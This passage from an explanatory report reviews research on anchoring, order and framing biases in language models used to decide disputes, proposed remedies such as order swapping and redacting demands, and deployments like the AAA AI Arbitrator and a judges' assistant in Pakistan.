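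The writers have a financial interest in this conclusion. In an earlier paper, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) list Arbitrus as the property of Fortuna Arbitration, which has applied for a US patent. Gandall is the company's chief executive, and McLaren, who also co-wrote the reply, is its chief technology officer.

A perfect score is stronger evidence of consistency when the test includes more rewordings. If a system gives the same answer to 20 random rewordings of a question, it could still answer differently on as many as 14% of such rewordings, at the 95% confidence level. If it gives the same answer to 2,000, that limit falls to 0.15%.

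A program that always ruled for the claimant would pass Choi's test, though Kieffaber and colleagues call that test the defining test of fitness to judge and "amendable consistency" a judge's highest purpose. A fair test would also change facts that matter, such as whether the engineer's report found the drains defective, and check that the verdict changes when it should.

A classifier can also respond to irrelevant material. Jev chooses from a list of options, and the dice in the shoplifting case still slightly shifted the sentences it gave. This is not direct evidence about Arbitrus, which is a different system, but it shows that choosing from a list does not by itself prevent such effects. Arbitrus also produces written opinions. Its makers graded 100 of them and reported no hallucinations and two ungrounded sources. Rewording could affect the reasons given in an opinion even if the verdict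 never changed.

### Asking for approval or for rejection

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, tested whether wording a request positively or negatively changes how models treat different groups of people. In one of their cases, a retired teacher files an insurance claim for flood damage. Her policy covers "sudden and accidental water damage", the amount is reasonable, and she has never claimed before. The researchers end one version by asking whether the insurer should approve the claim, and the other by asking whether it should reject it.

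The researchers built such pairs from a set of 9,450 yes-or-no decisions about people of different ages, races and genders. A language model rewrote the final question in the opposite form without changing the description of the person, and people checked the results. The favourable answer is "yes" to the positive question and "no" to the negative one.

For each form, Lim and colleagues calculated a bias score. They converted the probability p of a favourable answer into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and subtracted the average for a majority group, such as men, from the average for another group, such as women. Their measure of *framing disparity* is the bias score under the positive form minus the score under the negative form:

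FD = bias(positive) − bias(negative).

Qwen2.5-7B had the largest disparity for women. Its bias score was 0.090 under the positive form, slightly in women's favour, and −0.694 under the negative form. If a man had a 50% chance of a favourable decision under both forms, a comparable woman would have a 52% chance when the model was asked whether to approve and 33% when it was asked whether to reject.

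Framing disparity compares groups, so it can miss a framing effect that is the same for every group, and that effect matters more in an ordinary dispute. Suppose a model decides for 80% of claimants when asked whether to approve the claim, but for only 40% when asked whether to reject it. If men and women are affected equally, the disparity is zero, although half the claimants who won under the first wording would have lost under the second. A court would need to know both the disparity and the overall effect of the wording.

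The two questions are also not always legally equivalent. If the file leaves the cause of the flood uncertain, a careful reader might answer no to both, because the evidence establishes neither a right to payment nor a ground for refusal. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, so an experimenter could state it in both prompts. Any difference that remained would then be an improper effect of wording.

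Lim and colleagues also used two other sets of questions. The first describes a short scene and asks a question that the scene gives too little information to answer, such as which of two party guests was "acting calm and reasonably" or, in the negative form, "acting irrationally". The models relied on stereotypes about twice as much when the question was negative. The second set contains loaded questions about social groups, and its positive questions drew more harmful answers. "Why are thin people always so active?" may be harder to recognise as a stereotype than "Why are fat people always so lazy?"

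### Model size and the proposed correction

The eight models in the main tests date from 2023 to 2025 and have 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so they are small by current standards. Lim and colleagues report that framing disparity generally shrinks as models grow, with exceptions. For decisions about women, the pattern is weak. These are the sizes of the disparity, ignoring its direction, before and after the correction they propose:

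| Model | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.239 | 0.045 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.036 | 0.126 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.051 | 0.141 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.783 | 0.107 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.082 | 0.047 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.050 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.095 | 0.066 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.006 | 0.063 |

The larger Llama model had a smaller disparity than the smaller one, but the larger Gemma model had nearly twice the disparity of the smaller one. The middle-sized Qwen model had by far the largest disparity in its family. Lim and colleagues also tested five models of 30 to 72 billion parameters on the other two sets of questions. Disparities remained, but those tests did not include decisions such as the flood claim.

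The correction requires four calls to the model. The model first answers the question as written. It then rewrites the question in the opposite form, writes a guideline that would produce consistent and unbiased answers to both versions, and checks its first answer against the guideline, revising it if necessary. This resembles the advice to human judges to consider a right both as a gain and as a loss.

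On the questions about people in short scenes, the correction reduced framing disparity by 92% on average. But the right answer to all of those questions is "unknown", and the instructions for the guideline recommend "cannot determine" whenever evidence is insufficient, which gives the model a strong hint. A court cannot give that answer, because it must decide the case even when the evidence is poor.

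The results for decisions about women are a better guide to the correction's effect, but they are less impressive. The average disparity across the eight models fell from 0.17 to 0.07, mostly because of Qwen2.5-7B. Without that model, the average fell only from 0.08 to 0.07. The disparity grew in three of the eight models, so the correction may help a model with a large disparity but add small errors to one that was already consistent.

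### Wording a choice as a gain or a loss

Approval and rejection are opposite answers to one request, whereas the experiments in *Gains, Losses, and Judges* changed the reference point, for example by describing the same bankruptcy plan as paying $200,000 or leaving $400,000 unpaid. Lim and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Suri and colleagues in which GPT-3.5's answers depended on whether the prompt was worded in terms of gains or losses. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a general test like this does not show how a model would rule on a legal claim.

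The vaccine and bankruptcy cases gave the cleanest results with judges, so they would be the best ones to try on current models, with some changes. Training data probably includes many discussions of the disease problem behind both cases, so the experimenter should use a new setting and new numbers. The bankruptcy plan should state that the creditors will receive "exactly" $200,000, so that the figure can't be read as a minimum. The experimenter could run each version hundreds of times and compare the shift in the model's answers with the shift in the judges' answers.

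### The cause of a claimant's need

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested how much the stated cause of a person's hardship affects the money that models give. Lukk wrote 75 short appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, with five versions of each of 15 situations, based on patterns in 1.3 million GoFundMe fundraising campaigns. In the five versions of one rent appeal, the person asking either gave no cause, had lost a job after months of weak sales, had quit in the hope of finding better work, had been fired for missing shifts because of drinking, or had been fired for the same reason but was now in treatment and over 30 days sober.

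The names at the top of the appeals suggested different races and genders. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated single appeals, ranked groups of them, and divided $10,000 among the people in a group. These were the average differences in the money they gave:

| Comparison | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| External cause against the person's own choice | $469 | $336 to $603 |
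| Own choice against a stigmatised cause, such as drinking | $691 | $543 to $840 |
| Stigmatised cause with a stated effort to change, against the same cause without one | $795 | $355 to $1,234 |

These differences are large, since an equal division among five people would give each $2,000. The gaps between races and genders were much smaller. When the appeals in a group differed only in the names, most models divided the money equally, and the average gap was $36 for race and $25 for gender. When the appeals also described different situations, which made the comparison less obvious, the gaps grew to $121 and $102. Lukk averaged the absolute values of these gaps, so random variation inflates them, and the true gaps may be even smaller relative to the effect of the cause.

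Whether the cause should matter depends on the rules of the fund. A charity may choose to favour people who lost their jobs through no fault of their own, and some unemployment schemes distinguish between people who quit and people who were laid off. If a fund must allocate by need alone, the cause should not matter. Lukk told the models only that they were evaluating funding requests, not what should count, so the results show the models' default preferences rather than failures to follow a rule.

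This may be why the models reacted so strongly to personal circumstances, whereas GPT-4o ignored a defendant's sympathetic traits in Posner and Saran's experiment, where the appeal depended on a question of law. An experimenter could test this explanation by giving models Lukk's appeals with an added rule that the fund must consider only the amount needed and the deadline. A model that still gave less to the person who drank would be breaking the rule.

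Models that performed better in general gave the cause at least as much weight as weaker models did. On Lukk's measure of how closely allocations follow the usual human pattern, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.33 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.30, compared with 0.46 for the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Lukk took that pattern from welfare surveys and did not ask people to divide the same money, so it is unknown whether the models were harsher than people would be. Lukk also warns that a high score means agreement with a human pattern that may itself be unfair.

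A complaints service that lets parties tell their stories in their own words should expect details about why someone is short of money. Its prompt should state which questions those details may influence.

### Defendants who speak to model jurors

Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested whether telling their own story helps criminal defendants when language models play the jurors. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 disputed criminal cases, with two alternative defendants for each case and a statement of about 15 sentences for each defendant. A practising lawyer reviewed the material. Twenty models then played 12 jurors with different backgrounds and political views, and decided each case with and without the statement.

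Wu measured the severity of a verdict on a scale from 0 (not guilty) to 15 (the most serious crime). These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Average change in severity after the statement | Verdict milder | Verdict harsher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.55 | 15.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | −0.33 | 14.1% | 9.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.31 | 18.7% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.06 | 8.3% | 8.8% |
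| GPT-5.5 | +0.11 | 8.8% | 9.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.39 | 7.9% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 | +0.59 | 11.2% | 18.9% |

The statement made the average verdict harsher for 15 of the 20 models, although most individual verdicts stayed the same. Some of the changes are probably noise, because Wu did not repeat identical prompts and most models ran at a temperature of 0.2. GPT-5.4's verdicts became milder almost as often as they became harsher, as random variation would produce. Noise is a less likely explanation for the lopsided results for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6.

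A harsher verdict after a defendant's statement is not necessarily a mistake, because the statement may contain an admission that a human juror could properly count against the defendant. In one case, a woman is accused of killing her partner with a kitchen knife that has her fingerprints on it. Her statement that he came at her with a bottle and she reacted in panic supports self-defence but also amounts to an admission that she stabbed him. In a bribery case, a juror played by Claude Haiku 4.5 acquitted the defendant without his statement but convicted him with it, partly because of "his own admission".

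The statements also contain material that should not affect guilt, such as the woman telling the jury that she is a mother and that she is sorry beyond words. Remorse can be a reason for a lighter sentence, but it does not show whether she acted in self-defence. Wu used ratings of how emotional and how remorseful each statement was to separate these influences. More emotional statements were associated with milder verdicts in a modest majority of models. More remorseful statements were associated with milder verdicts in fewer models, and remorse had no clear association with verdicts in half the models. These are only correlations, because GPT-5.4 wrote each statement as a whole and the more emotional ones may also have contained better or worse defences.

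The most consistent effect was that jurors tended to respond more favourably to statements from defendants whose backgrounds suited the jurors' own political views. No model showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The law gives jurors no reason to do this, but Wu had told the models to play people with particular political views, so they may have been following instructions. The result is useful to lawyers who rehearse trials with simulated juries, but it is weak evidence about an adjudicator model, which would have no political role to play.

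A better test for courts would give a single neutral decider several versions of the same statement. Every version would contain the same account of the bottle and the same admission. One would state them plainly, another would add an apology, and a third would add a description of the defendant's fear and her child. Any difference between the verdicts could then come only from the additions. However, the defendant's fear may be relevant to self-defence, while her being a mother is not.

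## Causes inside the model and tests of remedies

Changing a prompt and recording the verdict shows that an anchor or the order of presentation matters, but not how it acts inside the model. When a developer has published a model's weights, researchers can also inspect the calculation between prompt and answer. Most of this work uses small open models and estimation questions, such as how many fjords Norway has, so it offers only indirect evidence of how a larger model decides a dispute.

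### Following an anchor through the network

A language model represents each token of the prompt as a long list of numbers, called its internal state, and updates these states in a series of layers. In each layer, an attention module adds information from other tokens to each token's state, and a feed-forward module then processes each state separately. The last token's final state determines the probabilities for the next token.

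*Activation patching* tests which of these states carry an anchor's influence. Suppose a model values the builder's extras at 24,000 when the file mentions the demand of 60,000, but at 18,000 when a row of Xs takes the number's place. An experimenter could trace the difference in four steps:

1. Run the model on the file with the Xs and save every internal state.
2. Run it on the file with the number.
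3. During the second run, replace one state, such as that of a single token in layer 10, with the saved one, and let the model finish.
4. See whether the valuation moves from 24,000 towards 18,000.

If the valuation falls from 24,000 to 19,000, that state carried most of the anchor's influence, but if it doesn't change, the influence passed through other states. Repeating the test for every token and layer shows which states carry the influence. The Xs must take up as many tokens as the number did, so that token positions match in the two runs.

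Huang and colleagues used a related method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with ten questions on which the model had shown anchoring. They scrambled important words with random noise, then restored the original state of one word in one layer and measured how far the model's prediction recovered. This measures how much the model relies on a word, which is not quite the same as measuring how an anchored run differs from an unanchored one. The anchor mattered only before the middle of the model's 32 layers, and it did not clearly matter more than the words naming the subject of the question. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is a shallow effect.

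That conclusion may be too strong. In the early layers, attention can pass the anchor's influence on to later words. Restoring the anchor's own state after that point would change nothing, even if those later words still carried the influence. The researchers checked most of the other words only as averages, which could hide the effect of one important word.

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (June 2026), Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman compared model runs with and without an anchor. They took 100 estimation questions with nine possible answers each and added a sentence about a slot machine that had stopped on a low or a high number. In the control prompts, Xs replaced the number. They tested a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, each before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

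The researchers ranked the connections between modules by their estimated contribution to the anchor's effect. They then kept the top-ranked connections at their unanchored values, set everything else to its value from the anchored run, and measured how much of the unanchored result this restored. Selections of connections scored 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is the best possible score, while selections of whole modules ranked with the same technique scored 0.60 to 0.71. The anchor's influence therefore seems to travel along particular connections instead of being confined to a few faulty modules.

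Low and high anchors acted largely through the same connections. About two thirds of the top 5% overlapped, and the connections selected with one anchor worked almost as well for the other. Most of the influence was in the middle and late layers of Qwen but in earlier layers of Llama, so the result that Huang and colleagues found in Llama does not hold for every model family. Instruction tuning also changed which connections mattered most. With low anchors, the top 5% of the untuned Qwen model's own connections restored 92% of the gap between its anchored and unanchored results, while the top 5% from the tuned version restored only 29%. A developer who suppressed anchoring by altering such connections would have to check that the fix still worked after every further round of training.

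Low numbers lowered the tuned Qwen model's estimate and high numbers raised it on 66% of the questions when the model had nine answer options, but on only 2% when it had two. A map made with nine options may therefore not apply when a model chooses between two parties.

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, attributed answers to parts of the prompt instead of parts of the network. Each prompt had an opening scene, a comparison question, a request for an estimate, and an anchor. Valencia-Clavijo ran six small models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, on all 16 combinations of these four parts. The anchor's contribution to an answer was the average change in that answer's log probability from adding the anchor to each of the eight combinations of the other three parts.

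Higher anchors usually raised the estimates, but their contribution on this measure did not always increase. In GPT-Neo-125M, estimates often rose while the contribution fell. This may be because Valencia-Clavijo averaged the measure over all 101 possible answers, from 0% to 100%, so an anchor that makes high answers more likely and low answers less likely can leave the average unchanged. Valencia-Clavijo does not claim to have found an internal mechanism.

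The idea could still help a court because it can be used without access to the model's weights. An experimenter could include or omit the demand, each party's statement and the engineer's report in all 16 combinations, then calculate how much the demand adds to the award on average.

### Why a model favours early or late text

Most current language models are *transformers* in which each token can take in information only from itself and earlier tokens. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, this restriction, the *causal mask*, stops a model in training from using the words it has to predict. But it also makes positions unequal. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) gives the intuition that more tokens can take in information from an early token than from a later one, so the early token has more chances to influence the result.

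A three-token prompt shows how early tokens gain influence across layers. If each token draws equally on itself and every token before it, then after one layer the last token takes a third of its information from each of the three. After two layers, it takes 61% from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from itself, because the second token already contained information from the first.

A *residual connection* works in the opposite direction. It carries each token's previous state into the next layer, where the model adds the new information to it. If half of each state in the example comes from this connection, the shares after two layers are 32%, 24% and 44%, and the last token has the most influence. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) proves more generally, under an assumption about the pattern of attention, that the mask moves weight towards the beginning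 of the text with each layer, while stronger residual connections move it towards the end.

Measurements on trained models suggest that the second force can be the stronger one. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measured how much each position in a short text contributed to predicting the next word. Recency bias grew steadily from layer to layer, while primacy bias was slight and faded. Content words, such as nouns, showed more primacy bias than grammatical words, such as "of".

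None of this predicts which party a model will favour. In the split appeals, the Claude models favoured the second party and DeepSeek 3.1 with reasoning favoured the first, while GPT-4o-mini favoured different positions on different grading tasks. These models presumably share a basic design, so training and the kind of task must matter too. A service would have to measure the bias of its own model with its own prompt.

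### Telling the model to ignore the anchor or think first

The easiest remedy to apply is an extra instruction in the prompt. Lou (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested four such instructions on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The models answered 12 questions after seeing a low or a high prediction from a forecasting game. The four instructions were to reason step by step, to state general principles first, to ignore the prediction, and to reflect on the answer and correct it.

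None of the four extra instructions made a useful difference to anchoring. The anchoring index is each published shift divided by the gap between the two predictions, averaged over the 12 questions. For GPT-4o, it was 0.78 with no extra instruction and 0.80 to 0.89 depending on which instruction was added. For GPT-4, it was 0.88 with none and 0.87 to 0.92 with one. The instruction to ignore the prediction also described it as an expert's, which may have given the models a reason to use it.

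Newer tests have more varied results. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a warning protected GPT-4.1 from false labels on messaging campaigns that a smaller model had classified correctly, but not on those it had misclassified. On the misclassified campaigns, GPT-4.1 with the warning was correct in 30% of cases when it saw no earlier label and in 23% when it saw the wrong one. When GPT-4.1 scored a summary, the warning stopped it from giving lower scores after an earlier score of 1.0 than after a 3.9, but seeing any earlier score still lowered its own. The warning also raised the summary's score from 4.25 to 4.50 when there was no earlier score, so a service should test a warning on files without an anchor too.

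Instructing GPT-4.1 to analyse each case step by step improved some of its decisions but did not make them more independent of an earlier label. On the 222 campaigns that a small model had misclassified, the instruction raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 22% to 37% when the prompt contained no earlier label, and from 11% to 23% when it contained the wrong label. The wrong label therefore lowered its accuracy by about 14 percentage points with the instruction, compared with 10 without it. On the campaigns that the small model had classified correctly, the instruction lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76% to 68%, even with no label in the prompt.

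Huang and colleagues had the most success with telling the model to set independent criteria before accepting any reference value, and only then to answer. When a model first had to say whether the true figure was higher or lower than the anchor, this instruction cut the share of clearly anchored questions from 38% to 19% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 43% to 34.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. When the prompt merely mentioned an irrelevant number, the share rose from 29% to 33% for Llama and from 35% to 50% for Qwen. A party's demand is closer to the first kind of anchor, because the judge has to consider whether the sum is right, but a case file also contains many irrelevant numbers.

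Giving the models a helpful fact sometimes made anchoring worse. When the prompt contained irrelevant numbers, adding such a fact raised the share of questions on which Llama was anchored from 29% to 62%. The fact can itself contain a number. In the researchers' example, the number of households in the United Kingdom is given as background to a question about plastic waste.

Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce anchoring in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, an October 2026 study of seven models. But some models reasoned much less than the limit allowed. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 620 and GPT-5.1 used 118, so the experiment is weak evidence about how long deliberation affects anchoring in these two models.

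A simpler instruction in the same study looked more promising, as anchoring fell on all five test items when the models had to restate every number in the prompt before answering. If the instruction had no effect, this would still happen by chance about once in 32 attempts, so it needs a larger test. The result is also in some tension with Huang and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor less often in its reasoning on questions where it was less anchored. That finding was only a correlation, though, and restating a number on instruction may differ from discussing it unprompted.

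Takenami and colleagues tested warnings in simulated price negotiations. Telling the buyer that the seller was using an anchor reduced the buyer's loss but did not remove it. Two reasoning models, o1 and QwQ, resisted the anchor better than the other buyers when warned.

In tests on actual criminal cases, Bessis and colleagues tried three instructions to be careful, and none removed the order effect. A service that relies on a warning therefore needs evidence that the warning works for its own model and type of decision.

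### Accepting only verdicts that survive a swap

A service can guard against order effects by deciding each dispute twice, once with the builder's statement first and once with the householder's. Under the *two-order rule*, it accepts a winner only if the same party wins both times.

In the split appeals, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger reasoning budget had a flip rate of 18%. If it was given 100 similar disputes under this rule, the service would pay for 200 runs and get 82 verdicts, with 18 disputes left undecided. If a person needs three hours to decide each of those, they would take 54 hours in total.

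How a service treats the 18 disputes can create a new bias. It might rule for the defendant, reasoning that a claimant whose case fails in one order has not proved it. All 18 defendants would then win, even though the rule was meant to protect both sides. Or the service could repeat both runs until they agree, but this makes the model look more certain than it is. Suppose the builder wins 90% of runs when going first and 60% when going second, an average of 75%. If the service repeated the pair until both runs agreed, the builder would win 93% of the time.

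Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, measured the drawbacks of the two-order rule when models choose the better of two edits of the same picture. A verdict counted as correct if it matched human raters' preference. The first and third columns give the results with one fixed order, where missing verdicts were ties or unusable answers.

| Model | Pairs decided, one order | Pairs decided, two-order rule | Correct, one order | Correct, two-order rule |
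|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.7% | 80.8% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.6% | 76.7% | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.7% | 79.4% | 87.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o with a specialised scoring guide | 94.3% | 63.5% | 72.6% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 98.1% | 31.1% | 49.9% | 36.7% |

For four of the five models, the remaining verdicts were more accurate. The rule also discarded some correct verdicts, but the discarded verdicts were not very reliable. For GPT-5.5, it discarded about 12 verdicts per 100 pairs, and only slightly more than half of those were correct.

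Qwen3.5 Plus shows how the rule can fail. Swapping the pictures reversed 60.9% of its decisions, while repeating the identical prompt reversed 10.5%. The rule removed two thirds of its verdicts, and the rest matched the human preference only 37% of the time. A model can be wrong in both orders, so agreement does not establish that a verdict is right.

Suttle and Lillis swapped the parties in real appeals, so their flip rates estimate how many disputes the rule would leave undecided. The rates can't be used to tell whether the remaining verdicts would be more accurate, because those appeals had no agreed right answer. The rule also does nothing about anchors, since the builder's demand appears in both versions of the file.

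### Hiding the demand

An anchor that the model never sees cannot influence it. In the builder's case, a clerk or a program could remove the demand from the statements and letters. The model would then decide whether the householder owes anything for the extras, and value the sound work from the receipts and the engineer's report. The service would consult the demand only after the model had set this sum.

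A program can do the last step, because applying the Swiss or German limits on an award takes only simple arithmetic. Showing the model the demand and asking whether to revise its valuation would bring the anchor back.

Kapetanovic and colleagues favour removing the anchor, but they only left the earlier score out of some prompts and did not test removing it from a file that already contained it. A real case file is harder to edit this way. The householder may complain that the builder wants "three times what the drains cost", and the court fee or the choice of court may reveal roughly how large the claim is. An experimenter could check for such leaks by asking a second model to guess the demand from the edited file. If its guesses correlate with the real demands across many cases, the files still contain the anchor.

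Removing the demand also removes evidence, because a large claim may mean the builder did more work. The service can keep most of this information by deleting only the claimed prices from the builder's list of tasks, hours and materials. It should also keep the receipts, which are evidence of cost.

Some losses have no market price, such as the mental anguish of the worker in the television-show experiment. Without a demand, a model may have no guide to the usual size of an award and may base its figure on whatever other number the file contains. Bystranowski and colleagues suggested showing human deciders the average award in similar cases, which could also give a model a more relevant figure.

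Kapetanovic and colleagues worked with scored texts and messaging campaigns, so their results don't show how much redaction would improve awards in disputes. Researchers could start by giving a model the same building dispute with demands of 20,000 and 60,000, before and after redaction. If redaction works, the gap between the average valuations should disappear.

### Restating both petitions neutrally

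Each party chooses words that help its case. A clerk or a separate model could restate both petitions in the same plain form, setting out who claims what from whom and on what legal ground, and which facts the other side disputes. This would remove loaded language and differences in length, and reduce the advantage of the party with the better writer.

But even a plain summary has to describe the dispute from some starting point. "The builder seeks payment for work that the householder has kept" presents the extras as a gain for the householder. "The builder wants the householder to pay more than the contract price" starts from the price the householder has already paid, so any award looks like a further loss. "The householder has not paid the balance" implies that a fixed balance is due, which the court has yet to decide. A careful clerk could write any of these without meaning to take sides.

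A summary can also change the substance of a case. A request for a declaration that payment is due may turn into a request for payment. The person or model writing the summary might cut a sentence about a defendant's fear as mere emotion, even though the sentence supports a claim of self-defence. Even if the wording is neutral, one petition still comes first, so the order could still affect the decision.

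Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suspected that o1's summaries of appeals were slanted in this way. DeFrame's correction, which also relies on rewriting, increased the framing disparity in three of eight models.

A service could let each party correct the summary of its own petition, as long as the corrections do not reintroduce advocacy. It could also have the model decide the case from several independently written summaries, to reveal a framing effect that would not show up with a single "neutral" one.

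### Averages and panels

Averaging cannot remove a bias that all the runs share, and it can make a wrong award look precise. Suppose the builder's work is worth 18,000, the demand raises every valuation by 6,000, and random variation has a standard deviation of 4,000. A single valuation will typically be within about 4,000 of 24,000. Averaging 100 valuations divides the standard deviation by 10, the square root of the number of runs, so the average will typically be within 400 of 24,000, which is still 6,000 too high.

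Taking a majority vote over repeated runs can make a wrong decision more likely. Suppose a bias makes the householder win 60% of runs in a case that the builder should win. The builder's chance of winning falls from 40% with one run to about 2% with a majority vote over 101 runs.

Position bias is easier to average out, because the service can swap the order of the parties. If half the runs put the builder first and half put the householder first, a preference for the second position helps each party equally often. These effects cancel in the average if the preference is equally strong in both orders.

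An anchor is harder to reverse, but Lou tried by showing GPT-4 the low and high predictions together. On eight of the 12 questions, the two predictions lay on either side of the answer GPT-4 gave without them, and its answer after seeing both was close to that original one. For example, GPT-4 answered 68°F for the temperature in Ottawa without a prediction, and 68.5°F on average after seeing predictions of 60°F and 76°F. But 68°F is also the midpoint of the two predictions, so GPT-4 may have split the difference, which in a dispute would reward the party that names the more extreme figure. On the other four questions, its answers remained far from the original ones.

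A panel of different models can help if their biases point in different directions. Huang, Song and Chen tested this on image edits by putting five models' scores on a common scale and taking the median. They added details to the prompt or picture that should not have affected the scores. Naming the model that had produced the edit raised some judges' scores and lowered others', and the panel's score hardly changed. A false statement that earlier reviewers had rated the edit highly raised all five judges' scores and the panel's score. A sticker on the picture lowered all five judges' scores, and the panel's score fell by almost half a standard deviation.

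An earlier score for the same work would probably also bias a panel of models. In the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, all eight models gave lower scores on average after seeing a failing score, though only negligibly so for some. A panel that averaged all eight would have scored the texts about 0.25 points lower. If every member of a panel reads the same demand or slanted summary, their agreement is weak evidence that the decision is sound.

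Panels of models correct independent errors better than shared ones. If three models are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% when they always make the same errors. Models from different companies may still share errors because they learn from similar text. Panel members should also decide before seeing each other's answers, so that one member's figure does not anchor the rest.

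These panel results come from graded texts and pictures, not disputes. An experimenter could test a panel on disputes by comparing its flip rate and anchoring index with those of its best member. Three models cost roughly three times as much as one, which is hard to justify if the best member does as well alone.

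## Models in working dispute resolution

As of December 2026, at least one major arbitration institution offers a service in which a model drafts the award, and trial judges in Pakistan have had a custom-built AI assistant for research and drafting. In both cases a person makes the final decision, so the effect of any bias in the model depends on how closely that person follows the model's output.

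### The AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit body that administers private dispute resolution, launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025. The system began with two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone, and both parties must agree to use it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator* (2025), the AAA says it trained the model on more than 1,500 real construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. If high demands raised some of those awards, the model may have learned to award more when a party demands more.

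Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since February 18, the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI Arbitrator. The model drafts an award with brief reasons, which may include damages, legal fees and the division of costs. A human arbitrator reviews the draft and can approve, edit or rewrite any part. In an earlier version, the association described the human's task as reviewing, validating and finalizing the decision. The current version adds "revising as needed".

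It is less clear what the human has to check. In *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (October 2025), the American Arbitration Association promises that an experienced arbitrator will validate every output for "logic, fairness, and legal soundness". The rules require diligence and good faith but no particular steps, such as comparing the model's summary with the exhibits or settling on a figure before reading the draft.

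The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises on its *AI Arbitrator* page that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less. The page gives no case count or accuracy figure and reports no swap, anchor or wording tests. The AAA had published the same 20–25% time saving before the launch, so the figure cannot originally have come from completed cases. The tool had not issued its first award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* gives a more optimistic AAA projection of 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40–50%.

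### An assistant for judges in Pakistan

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, and its courts had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges from 118 courts into three groups. One group received the tool and training in using it, another received the tool and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the course.

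Judges who received the specific training used the tool about four times as much as those who took the general course. Court records exist only for whole districts, so the researchers compared districts with more and fewer trained judges. At the median level of exposure, a district resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, 6.3% above the average. Appeals fell slightly, and the researchers found little sign that written opinions had got worse.

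This is good evidence on speed but much weaker evidence on anchoring, order and framing, because a party who does not know that the order of the file influenced the ruling has no reason to appeal on that ground. The researchers also looked for changes in how opinions discuss gender and religion and found little change, but an opinion without biased language can still award too much.

Most of the judges' requests were for legal research or help with writing. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that about a fifth were for more substantive work, such as evaluating a decision or drafting the reasoning. Training made judges more likely to decide the case themselves and use the tool only to write up their reasons. A judge who works this way cannot take the outcome from the draft, but the wording of an earlier research question could still introduce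 a frame. For example, "Must an owner pay for work he has accepted?" and "Can a builder charge for work without an agreed price?" may bring back different law for the same dispute.

### The builder's claim, step by step

Suppose the builder and the householder agree to use the AAA's service for the kitchen extras. The builder fills in an online form describing the dispute and claiming 60,000, and pays a fee of $2,500. The service now has a figure that can act as an anchor, before it has any evidence. The rules limit the model and the human arbitrator to the parties' later submissions, which may keep the form out of the model's prompt. But the builder will almost certainly repeat the figure in the statement, so hiding the demand would mean removing it there too.

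The builder then files a submission, the householder answers within 10 business days, and the builder may reply, so the claimant speaks both first and last. If the householder files a counterclaim over the defective work, for another $2,500, they get a final reply, but only about the counterclaim. The rules do not fix the order in which the model reads these documents. If the software always lists the claimant first, a position bias like those in the split appeals will favour the same side in every dispute.

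Next, the model summarises each side's claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties correct the summaries. They also comment on a summary of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of key issues. This guards against omissions, because the householder would notice if the engineer's report were missing. Framing is harder to catch. "The householder has not paid for the drains" and "the parties never agreed a price for the drains" are both true, and a householder without a lawyer might not object to the first.

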